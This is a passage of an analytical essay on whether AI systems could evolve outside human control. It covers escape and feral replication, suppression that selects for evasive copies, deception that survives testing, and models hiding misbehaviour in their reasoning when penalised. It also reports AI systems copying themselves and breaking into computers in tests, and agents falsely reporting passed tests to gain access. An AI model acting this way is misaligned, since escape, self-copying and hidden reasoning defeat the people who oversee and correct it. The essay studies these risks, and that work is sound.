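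A system could also leave the breeder scenario suddenly, if it escaped or someone released it. Domestication often makes animals and plants less fit for life in nature, but *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral organisms, notes that many have established themselves there. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Feral AI systems might likewise start out docile, but they would stay that way only if docility did not reduce the number of copies they made.

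Szathmáry is known for his work with John Maynard Smith on major evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single cells to many-celled bodies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight of these in nearly four billion years. Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could begin another. A virus can kill millions of people without any intelligence, and they think evolving AI systems could likewise become dangerous before reaching human-level intelligence. They therefore think the ability to keep evolving greater complexity may matter more than reaching that level.

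### Parasites in Tierra

Some evidence of what happens without a breeder comes from Tierra, a digital ecosystem that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions that could copy itself. It measured its own length, reserved a block of memory of that size, copied its instructions into the block one at a time, and started the copy as a separate program. Tierra occasionally introduced random errors, so the descendants varied.

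Each program received short turns on the processor. When the memory filled up, Tierra deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Ray gave the programs no task or score. They competed only for memory and processor time, and the ones that copied themselves fastest became common.

Shorter programs took less time to copy, so selection favoured them. Programs of about 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the part needed for copying and could reproduce only by running a neighbour's copying instructions. Ray had not programmed these parasites. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Later, "hyperparasites" appeared. When a parasite tried to use their instructions, they took over its processor time and used it to copy themselves.

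Boudry accepts that Tierra produced selfish replicators, deception and evolutionary arms races much like those in nature. None of this required intelligence or a motive to cheat, because a program that used its neighbour's instructions had fewer of its own to copy.

Tierra also made survival easy for its programs. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* points out that Tierra's designer, Ray, built in the robustness that living things must maintain for themselves. For example, programs could run a neighbour's instructions but could not overwrite them. A feral AI system would have to find its own computers, pay for or steal time on them, and recover when someone switched them off. Ray also supplied the first self-copying program. Tierra is therefore better evidence of what happens after unsupervised copying starts than of how likely it is to start. *Co-evolution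 of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which self-replication can emerge without a programmer writing it.

### Why imperfect suppression can backfire

If AI systems started to spread by themselves, people would try to delete them. Müller and colleagues warn that any attempt that doesn't fully succeed will favour systems that can evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

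Suppose a million copies of a program are running on computers around the world, and a security tool removes 99% of them in each sweep. One copy in 10,000 has a heritable difference that lets it escape half the time. Between sweeps, each surviving copy becomes ten.

| After sweep | Ordinary copies left | Resistant copies left | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |
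| 3 | 100 | 1,250 | 93% |
| 4 | 10 | 6,250 | 99.8% |

The total falls from a million to 1,250 after the first two sweeps, which looks like a success, but by the fourth it has risen to 6,260, and nearly all the remaining copies are resistant. The tool removed the resistant type's competitors, though it didn't create that type. Without the sweeps, resistant copies would have had no advantage and would have stayed at one in 10,000.

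The example also shows when suppression can work. If defenders had acted when there were only 1,000 copies, probably none would have been resistant. A second tool that worked in a different way would also help. If one copy in 10,000 resists each tool and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in 100 million resists both. Doctors combine drugs against tuberculosis for the same reason. If the copies are all identical, or cannot pass on their differences, the sweeps cannot make later copies more resistant.

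The same problem can arise under a breeder, because developers who reject every version that they catch misbehaving also favour versions that hide it.

### Selecting for intelligence

Müller and colleagues have a further objection to the comparison with farm animals. Breeders have mostly selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which have little effect on whether people can control them. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. People control animals largely because people are more intelligent, so selecting AI systems for intelligence reduces the advantage that human control depends on.

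Boudry replies that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. After decades of improvement, chess computers play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation would have to be deliberately programmed or evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that a system can be skilled without being ambitious, but it is less helpful on control, because skill at chess is useless for anything else. An agent that can find security flaws for its owner could use the same ability to get past its owner's safeguards. It might never do so, but the owner would have to rely more on its dispositions and less on its inability to escape. Sheepdogs are perhaps a fairer comparison. Farmers have bred them to be both clever and obedient, which shows that the two traits are compatible, but no sheepdog has come close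 to being able to outwit its breeders.

### How fast AI could evolve

Biological evolution is slow partly because useful mutations arise by chance and children do not inherit what their parents have learned. AI systems could avoid both limits. Copying a model's parameters passes on what it has learned, and a designer, human or machine, can add a missing ability without waiting for it to arise by chance. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, Steels called the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

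Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways in which a population can adjust to a changed environment. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and selection makes the better-adapted ones more common. In Lamarckian evolution, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, individuals learn and pass on their improvements to their offspring. In agent-directed evolution, individuals also decide how many variants of themselves to produce, test them, and continue from the best.

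The model uses the setting of Brennan and colleagues' earlier work, in which a lineage grows fastest when the share of its members choosing an action equals *p*, the fraction of generations in which that action succeeds. If a fraction *f* choose it instead, the lineage loses growth equal to

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret. It is zero when *f* equals *p* and, for small errors, roughly quadruples when the error doubles. Suppose an action used to succeed in 20% of generations and now succeeds in 80%. A lineage in which only 20% of members choose it has a growth regret of 0.83, so its average growth factor is about 44% of the best possible.

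Darwinian selection alone can correct this only if some individuals already have a better tendency. If one in a million chooses the action 80% of the time and the rest choose it 20% of the time, selection needs about 22 generations on average to bring the population's behaviour within one percentage point of the ideal. If only one in a trillion has the better tendency, it takes about 38 generations.

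With learning, a lineage can reach the right tendency even if no member has it at the start. Suppose each generation closes 30% of the remaining gap and passes on the improvement. The lineage gets within one percentage point of the right tendency in 12 generations, or in five if testing several variants raises the figure to 60%. These percentages are invented, but Lo and Zhao prove that when learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is fastest and Darwinian evolution is slowest.

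In the model, adding variants always speeds up adaptation, but each added variant helps less than the last. Even in the most favourable case, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On hard problems, the gain approaches a fixed limit. When trials use up resources, more variants are worth testing if each trial uses little, the problem is easy or learning is weak.

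Lo and Zhao cite a real example of rapid search. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had produced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents working at once found the solution in 88 hours by sharing intermediate results and building on the promising ones. This resembles evolution in that the agents varied ideas and kept some of them, but they did not need to control their own reproduction to do it.

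Faster adaptation can also take a population further in the wrong direction. Suppose 80% is still the best figure in the example above, but the agents' test mistakenly rewards them for approaching 95%. A lineage that starts at 20% improves until it reaches 80%. It then gets worse while its test scores continue to rise, and ends up with an average growth factor about 13% below the best possible. Testing more variants gets it there sooner. Lo and Zhao say natural selection can eventually correct the error, because it acts on actual results instead of test scores, but the correction may be slow. The correction also helps people only if the environment rewards what they want.

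### Many breeders

Boudry and Friederich's argument seems to assume that a few companies decide which AI systems survive. Müller and colleagues object that this is false of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users, hobbyists and competitors help decide which versions of these models spread, a process that Müller and colleagues say looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers.

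Boudry answers that breeding doesn't require a central authority. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless, often unconscious decisions by thousands of people. He adds that if people want different things, AI systems should develop in different directions, which makes it less likely that they will all turn out selfish. An AI system that a criminal adapts for fraud would still be domesticated in his sense, however much harm it did.

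He is right that having several selectors is different from having none, and their different aims probably make a uniform population of selfish systems less likely. But having more selectors also means more people could make a serious mistake. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of releasing a system that can copy itself without permission, the chance of at least one release within a year would be about 63%. A program that copies itself could then spread far beyond the group that made it, unlike a vicious dog bred in one kennel.

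As a remedy, the scientists want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Nobody has such control over models that people have already downloaded. It could apply to new models only if governments restricted their release, and people would then lose the benefits of studying and adapting them freely.

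### Deception and the limits of testing

Breeders can select against a fault only if they notice it. Müller and colleagues wrote in April that AI systems already show skill at deception, and that hidden triggers, inputs that set off behaviour a model does not otherwise show, can survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry complained that they gave no source. Like Drexler, he thinks models behave this way mostly because they imitate human writing, so a model given a story about a rogue machine will continue it with rogue behaviour.

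Boudry says deception could only be a product of Darwinian evolution if it helped deceptive agents outcompete honest ones. He sees the opposite happening, since developers retrain models that they catch deceiving people. He also cites Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies now compete to build better-behaved models. Rinehart's evidence is that newer models score higher on tests of alignment, meaning how well they follow human intentions.

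In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) said in *Reply to Boudry* that it hardly matters whether the deception evolved or came from training. Either way, it gives an AI system leverage over people, especially if the system can also act on its own. That leverage could help the system gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Deception could therefore help cause uncontrolled evolution even if it did not first arise that way. Boudry was not persuaded, and repeated that a model that merely imitates a deceiver has no goals of its own.

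On the question of control, the scientists are more persuasive here. If an agent falsely reports that a test passed and an engineer therefore gives it access to more servers, it has that access even if it was only imitating a character. Boudry's distinction matters more for what the agent does next. An agent that was imitating a character might do nothing with the new servers, while one with a lasting goal might use them to copy itself.

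Müller and colleagues also argue that as AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model fails dangerously once in every million tasks, a developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If customers then give it 10 million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

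Boudry concedes that this is a risk but repeats that breeders have long managed without understanding how traits work. But dog breeders had advantages that AI developers lack. A dog that bit someone once in a million encounters would be very safe, and its bite would injure one person. An AI system can do many more things in a day than a dog does in its lifetime, and every copy may have the same fault.

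### How close the danger is

In the exchange, Boudry mainly argues that the scientists exaggerate how close AI is to a dangerous kind of evolution. He says that no AI system reproduces independently in the wild or has escaped the criteria that people set for it. Müller and colleagues reply that, in tests, AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have broken into computers to do it. They agree that this did not result from evolution, but they worry that a system that can copy itself could start an evolving population if it escaped.

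An evolving population would still need time. Boudry writes in one place of thousands of generations of blind selection and in another of millions of rounds. If a generation lasted an hour, 1,000 generations would take six weeks and a million would take 114 years. Agents that inherited what their predecessors had learned might need far fewer generations. But copying a large model takes expensive hardware, which would limit how many copies a feral system could run, and defenders would act against it while it evolved.

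Boudry finds it plausible that AI going feral is "bound to happen at some point", either by accident or because someone wants it to. His disagreement with the scientists about likelihood is therefore mostly about timing, and neither side estimates when it will happen.

They also argued about an analogy with COVID-19. In April, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always controlled AI systems. The scientists replied that he had misunderstood them. They meant that all conceivable routes for a new disease to pass from animals to humans were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

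The analogy here shifts from evolution to regulation. Boudry doubts that most virologists would agree about the routes, since many had expected the next pandemic to come from influenza, and nobody could have predicted the mutations that made the new virus so successful. He also says that banning markets that sell exotic animals would have lowered the risk but not removed it.

The phrase "all conceivable routes" is too broad, but regulators can see without predicting mutations that crowding wild animals together near people is dangerous. Similarly, regulators who don't know which AI agent would cause trouble could still restrict agents that can rent servers and copy themselves. Boudry's original objection is also limited, because software designed to spread doesn't need a long history in the wild, and computer worms had none.

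### Precaution

Because nobody knows how near the danger is, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They add that if the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

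Boudry thinks the precautionary principle is biased against new technology, because it counts the harm a technology might do and overlooks the harm of going without it. Opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and the resulting air pollution killed tens of thousands of people. During the COVID pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although it prevented more clots than it caused. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special caution, and mentions the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who criticises the principle but allows an "anti-catastrophe principle" for such cases.

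The Rio wording is more moderate than the scientists' use of it. It refers to cost-effective measures, so applying it requires comparing costs with benefits. A rule of always preparing for the worst expert forecast doesn't require this comparison and could justify almost any restriction. The difference matters little for a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves, because few people would lose anything from it, but it would matter a great deal for a ban on publishing open-weight models, which many people use for harmless purposes.

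Boudry also doubts that expertise in machine learning is enough to judge whether an AI system would have goals of its own, and wants to hear more from biologists and psychologists. That is a rather odd reply to this paper, since two of its three authors are biologists.

### Whether an arms race would end in defeat

Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that if AI systems did go feral, people would find it very hard to get rid of them, and that attempts to do so would favour resistant strains. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. But Boudry thinks the most likely result is a long arms race in which neither side wins for good.

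Boudry's closest comparison is with computer viruses. Some of them change their own code to escape detection, and a new one may spread freely for a while, but defenders catch up long before it infects every computer. This contest has lasted for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Similarly, in nature, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. Boudry expects people to use docile AI systems to hunt feral ones. He thinks humanity's survival would be at risk only if a rogue system improved so quickly that it won permanently before anyone could respond, which he considers very implausible.

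Boudry admits that humans are an exception, since they drove several large animals to extinction towards the end of the last ice age. He explains that those animals were far less intelligent than their hunters, whereas feral AI systems would face AI opponents.

A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, which is part of the reason such extinctions are rare. The same dependence would restrain feral AI systems for as long as people supplied their electricity and repaired their computers, but it would restrain them less if they could manage without people. A fungus that attacks frogs has driven dozens of species to extinction, partly because it can survive on other animals when one species disappears. Parasites can also do great harm without causing extinction. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people without coming close to wiping them out.

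Boudry's plan also requires docile AI defenders to become as capable as the systems they hunt. People would have to keep the defenders docile while selecting them for skill at breaking into other systems and shutting them down. If Müller and colleagues are right that selecting for ability makes control harder, that problem would be most serious with the defenders.

### Measuring when a system can evolve

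Müller and colleagues propose preventing an ecosystem scenario by restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures to work against deception and loss of control. A regulator would first have to know which systems were close to evolving without human control.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in the same journal, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for a test that regulators could apply. They say current rules are based mainly on what a model can do and how people intend to use it, and can miss the point at which a single system becomes a population of lasting agents that can change and undergo selection. They give the example of Continual Harness, a research system in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs.

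Rana and Singh would assess five properties:

- whether the system can start new copies of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist in later versions;
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or merging models;
- what selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at evading detection;
- what it can reach, including web browsers, cloud computers, robots and the workflows of institutions.

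The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth concerns how far an evolving population could spread. Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories and models each version came from. An investigator who found a deceptive agent could then use these records to trace its relatives and check whether the deceptive ones had left more successors.

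They would allow a release only if the system could not obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would also have to be able to revoke each variant, run it in a closed environment, keep independent logs of its riskier actions, and show that it still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

Despite the letter's title, most of these thresholds have no number attached. An inspector can check whether an agent is able to rent a server, but it is harder to say how much memory must persist before it counts as heredity. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with new diseases and use the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. For AI, the equivalent would be the average number of lasting copies each copy makes without human approval. An escaped population would shrink if this number were below one and would tend to grow if it were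 above one. Developers could estimate the number in a closed network before release, although it might be higher or lower on the open internet. They would have to repeat the test after major changes, because an agent that cannot spread today might learn how, and its copies would inherit what it had learned.

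## The argument that dependence on humans can favour helpful AI

Even AI systems that escaped human control would depend on people for a time, which might give an advantage to systems that treat people well. The English writer Samuel Butler made a similar suggestion in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand.

Butler thought machines were evolving, and that usefulness to people did for them what natural selection does for animals and plants. He expected machines to overtake humanity and keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would need people to feed them, help produce their young and mend them when they were sick. But he also thought machines would stop being entirely dependent on people once they could reproduce by themselves,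 and he ended his letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine.

Butler's comparison with livestock is not very comforting. Farmers depend on their hens, but many keep them in cages, because a caged hen still lays eggs. Depending on others is a reason to keep them alive and productive, but not necessarily to treat them kindly. Butler also did not consider that if many kinds of machine need people, each kind can leave the work of looking after people to the others.

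### Why general prosperity is not enough

In a preprint dated November 2026, Lo and Zhao model the coevolution of humans and AI, starting from Butler's conjecture. The individuals in the model are AI "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share a heritable policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao take to last between about three months and a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

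In each generation, an instance is either self-directed or helpful. A self-directed instance puts everything it earns into producing more instances. A helpful one, which Lo and Zhao call aligned, first spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health. Lineages differ in the share of their instances that help, and they pass this share on to their successors.

Prosperity alone cannot make helpfulness spread, even though healthier and richer people might build more data centres, which would benefit AI. Suppose helping leaves a lineage with 5% fewer descendants each generation, and the resulting prosperity gives every lineage 10% more. A helpful lineage then multiplies by 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 in each generation, while a self-directed rival, which gets the same benefit without helping, multiplies by 1.10. The helpful lineage therefore shrinks by 5% a generation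 relative to its rival.

Helpfulness can spread only if people favour the lineages that provide it. In the model, people give extra support to a helpful instance with probability *s* and to a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. This targeting accuracy, *s*, is 1 if people support every helpful instance and no self-directed ones, and 1/2 if they support both kinds equally often.

One form of support is a reward in normal times, such as money, data or hardware. Let *B* be the size of the reward, as a fraction of what an instance normally earns. On average, a helpful instance gains *sB* and pays *c*, while a self-directed instance gains (1 − *s*)*B* and pays nothing. Helping therefore at least pays for itself when

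(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*.

This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2*s* − 1 in place of relatedness. If helping reduces fitness by 5% and people are right 90% of the time, a reward of 6.25% is enough. If they are right only 60% of the time, the reward must be 25%, and if they choose at random, no reward is large enough. When the condition holds, selection favours lineages in which every instance helps.

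So far this resembles ordinary commerce, in which customers keep paying for good service. More surprisingly, Lo and Zhao find that some helpfulness can spread even if nobody rewards it in normal times.

### Helpfulness as insurance

The instances of a lineage share software, hardware and suppliers, so a flaw in the shared model, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can hit all of them at once. Lo and Zhao call such an event a shock. Afterwards, the instances need someone to restore them, and people may prefer to restore those that have helped.

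Suppose a shock hits in 2% of generations, helping reduces an instance's reproduction by 5%, people always identify the helpful instances correctly, and AI cannot restore itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock wipes it out, while one in which every instance helps survives shocks best but grows more slowly in every normal generation. As in Brennan and colleagues' model, a mixture does better than either extreme. After 100 generations with two shocks, a lineage in which 40% of instances help is about 3.4 times as large as one in which all help, and about 3.6 times as large as one in which only 10% do.

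The best mixture also depends on how well AI can recover without people. Let *h*<sub>H</sub> be the human restoration capacity, meaning the number of instances that carry on after a shock for each instance that people restore, and let *h*<sub>A</sub> be the number that carry on through the lineage's own efforts. If the chance of a shock is *p* and there are no rewards in normal times, selection favours a helpful share of

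*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*) + *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>] / (2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative and 100% if it is above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are frequent or helping is cheap. The rest is protection that a lineage gets without helping, either because people restore self-directed instances by mistake or because the lineage can restore itself.

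With a 2% chance of a shock and a 5% cost, the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy | AI's own restoration capacity, compared with the human one | Helpful share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 40% |
| 90% | none | about 28% |
| 90% | one fifth | about 3% |
| 90% | one quarter | 0% |

If accuracy falls below about 78%, selection favours no helpfulness at all, even if AI depends entirely on people for repairs. Once AI's own capacity reaches about 41% of human capacity, even perfect accuracy is not enough. But a small reward in normal times makes a large difference. In the second row, a reward of 3%, less than half of what would make helping advantageous on its own, raises the share from 28% to about 65%.

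The insurance works only if some instances help while others in the same lineage do not. Lo and Zhao examine in an appendix the case where copies of one model all behave alike, as they may. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. With the same shocks and costs, no self-restoration and 90% accuracy, it favours no helpfulness, compared with the 28% share in the table. It favours complete helpfulness only when accuracy exceeds about 92.5%. Since developers usually try to make their copies behave consistently, the intermediate shares in the table may be hard to achieve.

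### How the advantage can disappear

A lineage could spend its resources on its own backups instead of on people. Suppose people judge with 90% accuracy and their restoration capacity is 1. Each unit of resources spent on helping then secures 16 extra units of restoration after a shock. If each unit spent on backups secures only 15, selection favours helping. If better technology raises this to 17, selection favours backups alone, and the favoured helpful share drops from 28% to zero in one step. In the table, by contrast, the lineage's own capacity uses none of its resources, and the share declines gradually.

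Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance gets less help as the AI population grows. Suppose AI's own capacity starts at one twentieth of human capacity, again with 90% accuracy. Selection then favours a helpful share of about 22%. By the time the AI population has quadrupled, the ratio is one fifth and the helpful share has fallen to about 3%. The share reaches zero soon afterwards. Helpfulness does not return if AI can keep growing without people. Otherwise, later shocks reduce the population, and helpfulness may become worthwhile again.

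How serious this is depends on the kind of repair. Technicians who replace burnt-out hardware can visit only a limited number of data centres, but a software patch works for any number of copies. Elsewhere in their paper, Lo and Zhao assume that restoration does not get used up.

People may also stop judging which AI systems deserve their support. Judging takes effort, and everyone may benefit from helpful AI, including those who don't judge. Lo and Zhao model two heritable types of people, one that makes the effort to judge AI systems and one that restores them indiscriminately. If both types benefit equally, the judges have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. If the judges keep enough of the benefit for themselves, they can persist, but only if there are enough of them to begin with. In the example above, where judges are right 90% of the time and AI systems do not restore themselves,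 selection favours any helpfulness only if more than about 69% of people are judges.

Taken literally, this is the least realistic part of the model. Natural selection among people takes many generations, and people can change their habits much faster. They can also pay inspectors out of taxes, so that nobody avoids the cost. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real human responses depend on more complex institutions. But the problem of who pays for inspection does not depend on heredity. A hospital that spends a year testing an AI system pays for all of the testing, while every other hospital can use the results.

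### Punishing systems that only appear helpful

While people control deployment, they can restrict systems they judge to be self-directed, even before a failure occurs. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that reduces a system's number of successors. A system may help, accept the penalty, use resources to appear helpful, or use resources to reproduce outside human control.

In their example, people misjudge 10% of ordinary systems. The penalty is 10% for helping, 15% for appearing helpful and 20% for escaping control. The table gives each type's growth relative to that of a self-directed system with no penalty.

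| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Appears helpful | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real helpfulness does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A 10% penalty is too weak to remove the advantage of self-direction. At 90%, systems that only appear helpful do best, because people sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake but never detect the ones that only appear helpful.

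Better judgement would be more useful here than harsher punishment. If people misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, any penalty above about 11%, up to and including the maximum, would favour real helpfulness. But if appearing helpful were no harder than being helpful, no penalty would work. The model's assumption that impostors always fool the evaluators is pessimistic, since occasional discovery would make severe penalties work against them too. Lo and Zhao do cite evidence of the general problem. In experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2025, strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in AI models' written reasoning led the models to hide it instead of stopping.

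Control may also end. If people then supported all AI systems equally, and helpful systems left 5% fewer successors in each generation, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a self-directed one would fall to about 8% of its starting value within 50 AI generations, or about one human generation. The change could be much slower if people still favoured helpful systems somewhat. In three sets of simulations, the helpful share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation after control ended, although selection was moving it towards values between 20% and 48%. People who saw good behaviour for one human generation might therefore wrongly conclude that it would last.

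Control also requires people who can manage without AI, because nobody can credibly threaten to switch off a system they depend on. Lo and Zhao treat this independence as another form of insurance. Suppose independence reduces reproduction by 30% in normal times, and each human generation has a 6% chance of an AI failure during which only independent people reproduce. Selection then favours independence in only 20% of people. If AI becomes more reliable, this share falls, and so does people's power to impose penalties.

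### Whether the help would be enough

Selection can favour some helpfulness without favouring enough of it for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, each helpful instance adds to human population growth, each self-directed one reduces it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects have no upper limit, human survival depends on whether the benefits outweigh the harms. When a self-directed instance does as much harm as a helpful one does good, more than half of all instances must be helpful, so even the 40% in the best case above would be too little. If a helpful instance did three times as much good as a self-directed one did harm, more than 25% would have to be helpful, and a share of 28% would be just enough.

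Below the dividing line, the human population shrinks towards zero if AI can outgrow it without human help. This result depends on Lo and Zhao's assumption that self-directed AI harms people, which they build into the model and do not derive. A lineage that spent nothing on people but took nothing people needed would not drive the population towards zero. The model also measures human welfare only by population growth, so people could survive in it and still live badly.

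If AI has no way to restore itself, it cannot drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, it becomes less able to repair AI, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. AI then does less harm, and the human population recovers. This is the closest the model comes to supporting Butler, though human numbers can fall very low before they recover.

When AI can restore itself, the outcome may depend on luck. A growing human population has more capacity to restore AI. This favours more helpful AI, which in turn helps the population grow. The reverse happens when the population shrinks. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that began in the same state and differed only in when shocks occurred. In 52% of them, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one such run, five shocks during the first human generation slowed the growth of AI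 and gave the human population time to expand. In a run with only one shock in that period, AI grew too fast and the human population declined.

These results come from models, and nobody knows how often a failure would hit all the copies of an AI system, how accurately people can identify helpful systems, or how AI affects human population growth. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI could not restore itself and that people gave no rewards. Selection favoured a large enough share of helpful systems for humans to survive in only 2.4% of the combinations. With a 20% reward, the figure was 36.4%. Neither figure is the probability that humanity will survive, because other plausible ranges would give different results. But the difference between them suggests that people should reward helpful systems regularly rather than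 rely on those systems' need for repairs.

### Humans and AI as one unit of selection

Rewards and repairs influence two populations that still reproduce separately. The populations' interests would be closer if they could reproduce only together, as happened with mitochondria. These structures supply energy in human cells and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They now pass between generations inside their host's cells, so a mitochondrion that kills its host before the host reproduces usually leaves no descendants. Biologists call the emergence of such a combined unit an evolutionary transition in individuality.

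In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that people and AI could undergo a similar change. They would not need any initial tendency to cooperate, because outside circumstances can make a group reproduce as a unit. He illustrates this with an experiment in which researchers placed mixtures of two bacterial strains, one glowing red and the other green, in 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half of these communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mixture, both strains survived, because selection among the communities overcame the green strain's advantage within each one.

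Rainey imagines a rule that every child must receive an AI device with the contents of a parent's device copied onto it. Each person and device would then form a pair that differed from other pairs and passed its characteristics on to the pairs descended from it. If some pairs had more children than others, natural selection would act on the pairs. Rainey expects this to align the partners' interests and make them increasingly dependent on each other, until the rule was no longer necessary. He worries that governments or religious groups could use the copying to spread algorithms that served their own goals.

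Part of this already happens when parents hand down phones and subscriptions, but AI today mostly spreads in other ways. A company can send the same update to millions of devices, which removes the differences between families that selection would need. A child can also switch to another company's product. And because dozens of AI generations fit into one human generation, AI lineages could compete for users, data and computing power within a person's lifetime. The interests of the person and their AI would then conflict, much as those of a body and a cancer growing inside it do.

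In a later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026), he describes other ways people and AI might become linked. AI lineages might first evolve independently and then form partnerships with people, as separate species sometimes do. Their interests could still conflict, so both sides would need ways to punish cheating or switch partners. Large AI systems that never reproduced could also affect which people had children, without becoming part of a new individual. Rainey calls his analysis of human–AI relations speculative. The introduction to the journal issue that contained his 2023 paper, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, also calls this line of enquiry "more speculative" than the others in the issue.

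Even if such a partnership formed, people might not like their place in it. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that people could become essential but subordinate, like the mitochondrion, and that having created AI would not protect them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a version of this future in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. Michael Hochberg, Rainey's co-author on an earlier paper, says there that the change would not necessarily be threatening, since past transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. But people could still fare badly within a stable organisation.

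Rainey uses a company as an example of how this might begin in existing institutions. Companies compete, but they do not ordinarily produce offspring that resemble them. If an AI system stored a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, the owners could copy the system, install it elsewhere and recruit new staff around it. Markets would then select among combinations of people and AI, and the most successful might be those that kept only the employees who followed the system's decisions. The AI would depend on human workers, but it could replace any one of them, so its dependence would give an individual worker little protection.

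## Whether copies of an AI system would favour one another

A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model at once, and these copies increasingly work with one another. Hendrycks expects kin selection to make similar AI systems help each other at humans' expense. Exact copies seem the ideal case for kin selection, because they are as closely related as animal clones. But selection favours help between copies only under certain kinds of competition, and most of the favouritism researchers have found in current models has other likely causes.

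### Relatedness among copies

Suppose two models, A and B, start with equal numbers of copies and compete for the same customers. Each copy normally leaves ten successors. A's copies have a heritable tendency to help one another, so each gives up one successor to give another copy of A two more. Every copy of A then leaves 10 − 1 + 2 = 11 successors. After 25 generations, A's copies make up about 92% of the total.

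Copies of A are certain to share the helping tendency, so their relatedness is 1 and Hamilton's rule reduces to *b* > *c*. Selection therefore favours any sacrifice that gives another copy more than the helper loses, such as giving up all ten of its own successors so that another copy can have eleven more. Between full siblings, the recipient must gain more than twice what the helper loses.

This result depends on B being there. Relatedness compares the recipient of help with the average competitor. If the recipient carries the helping trait with probability *q* and the average competitor carries it with probability *p*, then

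*r* = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

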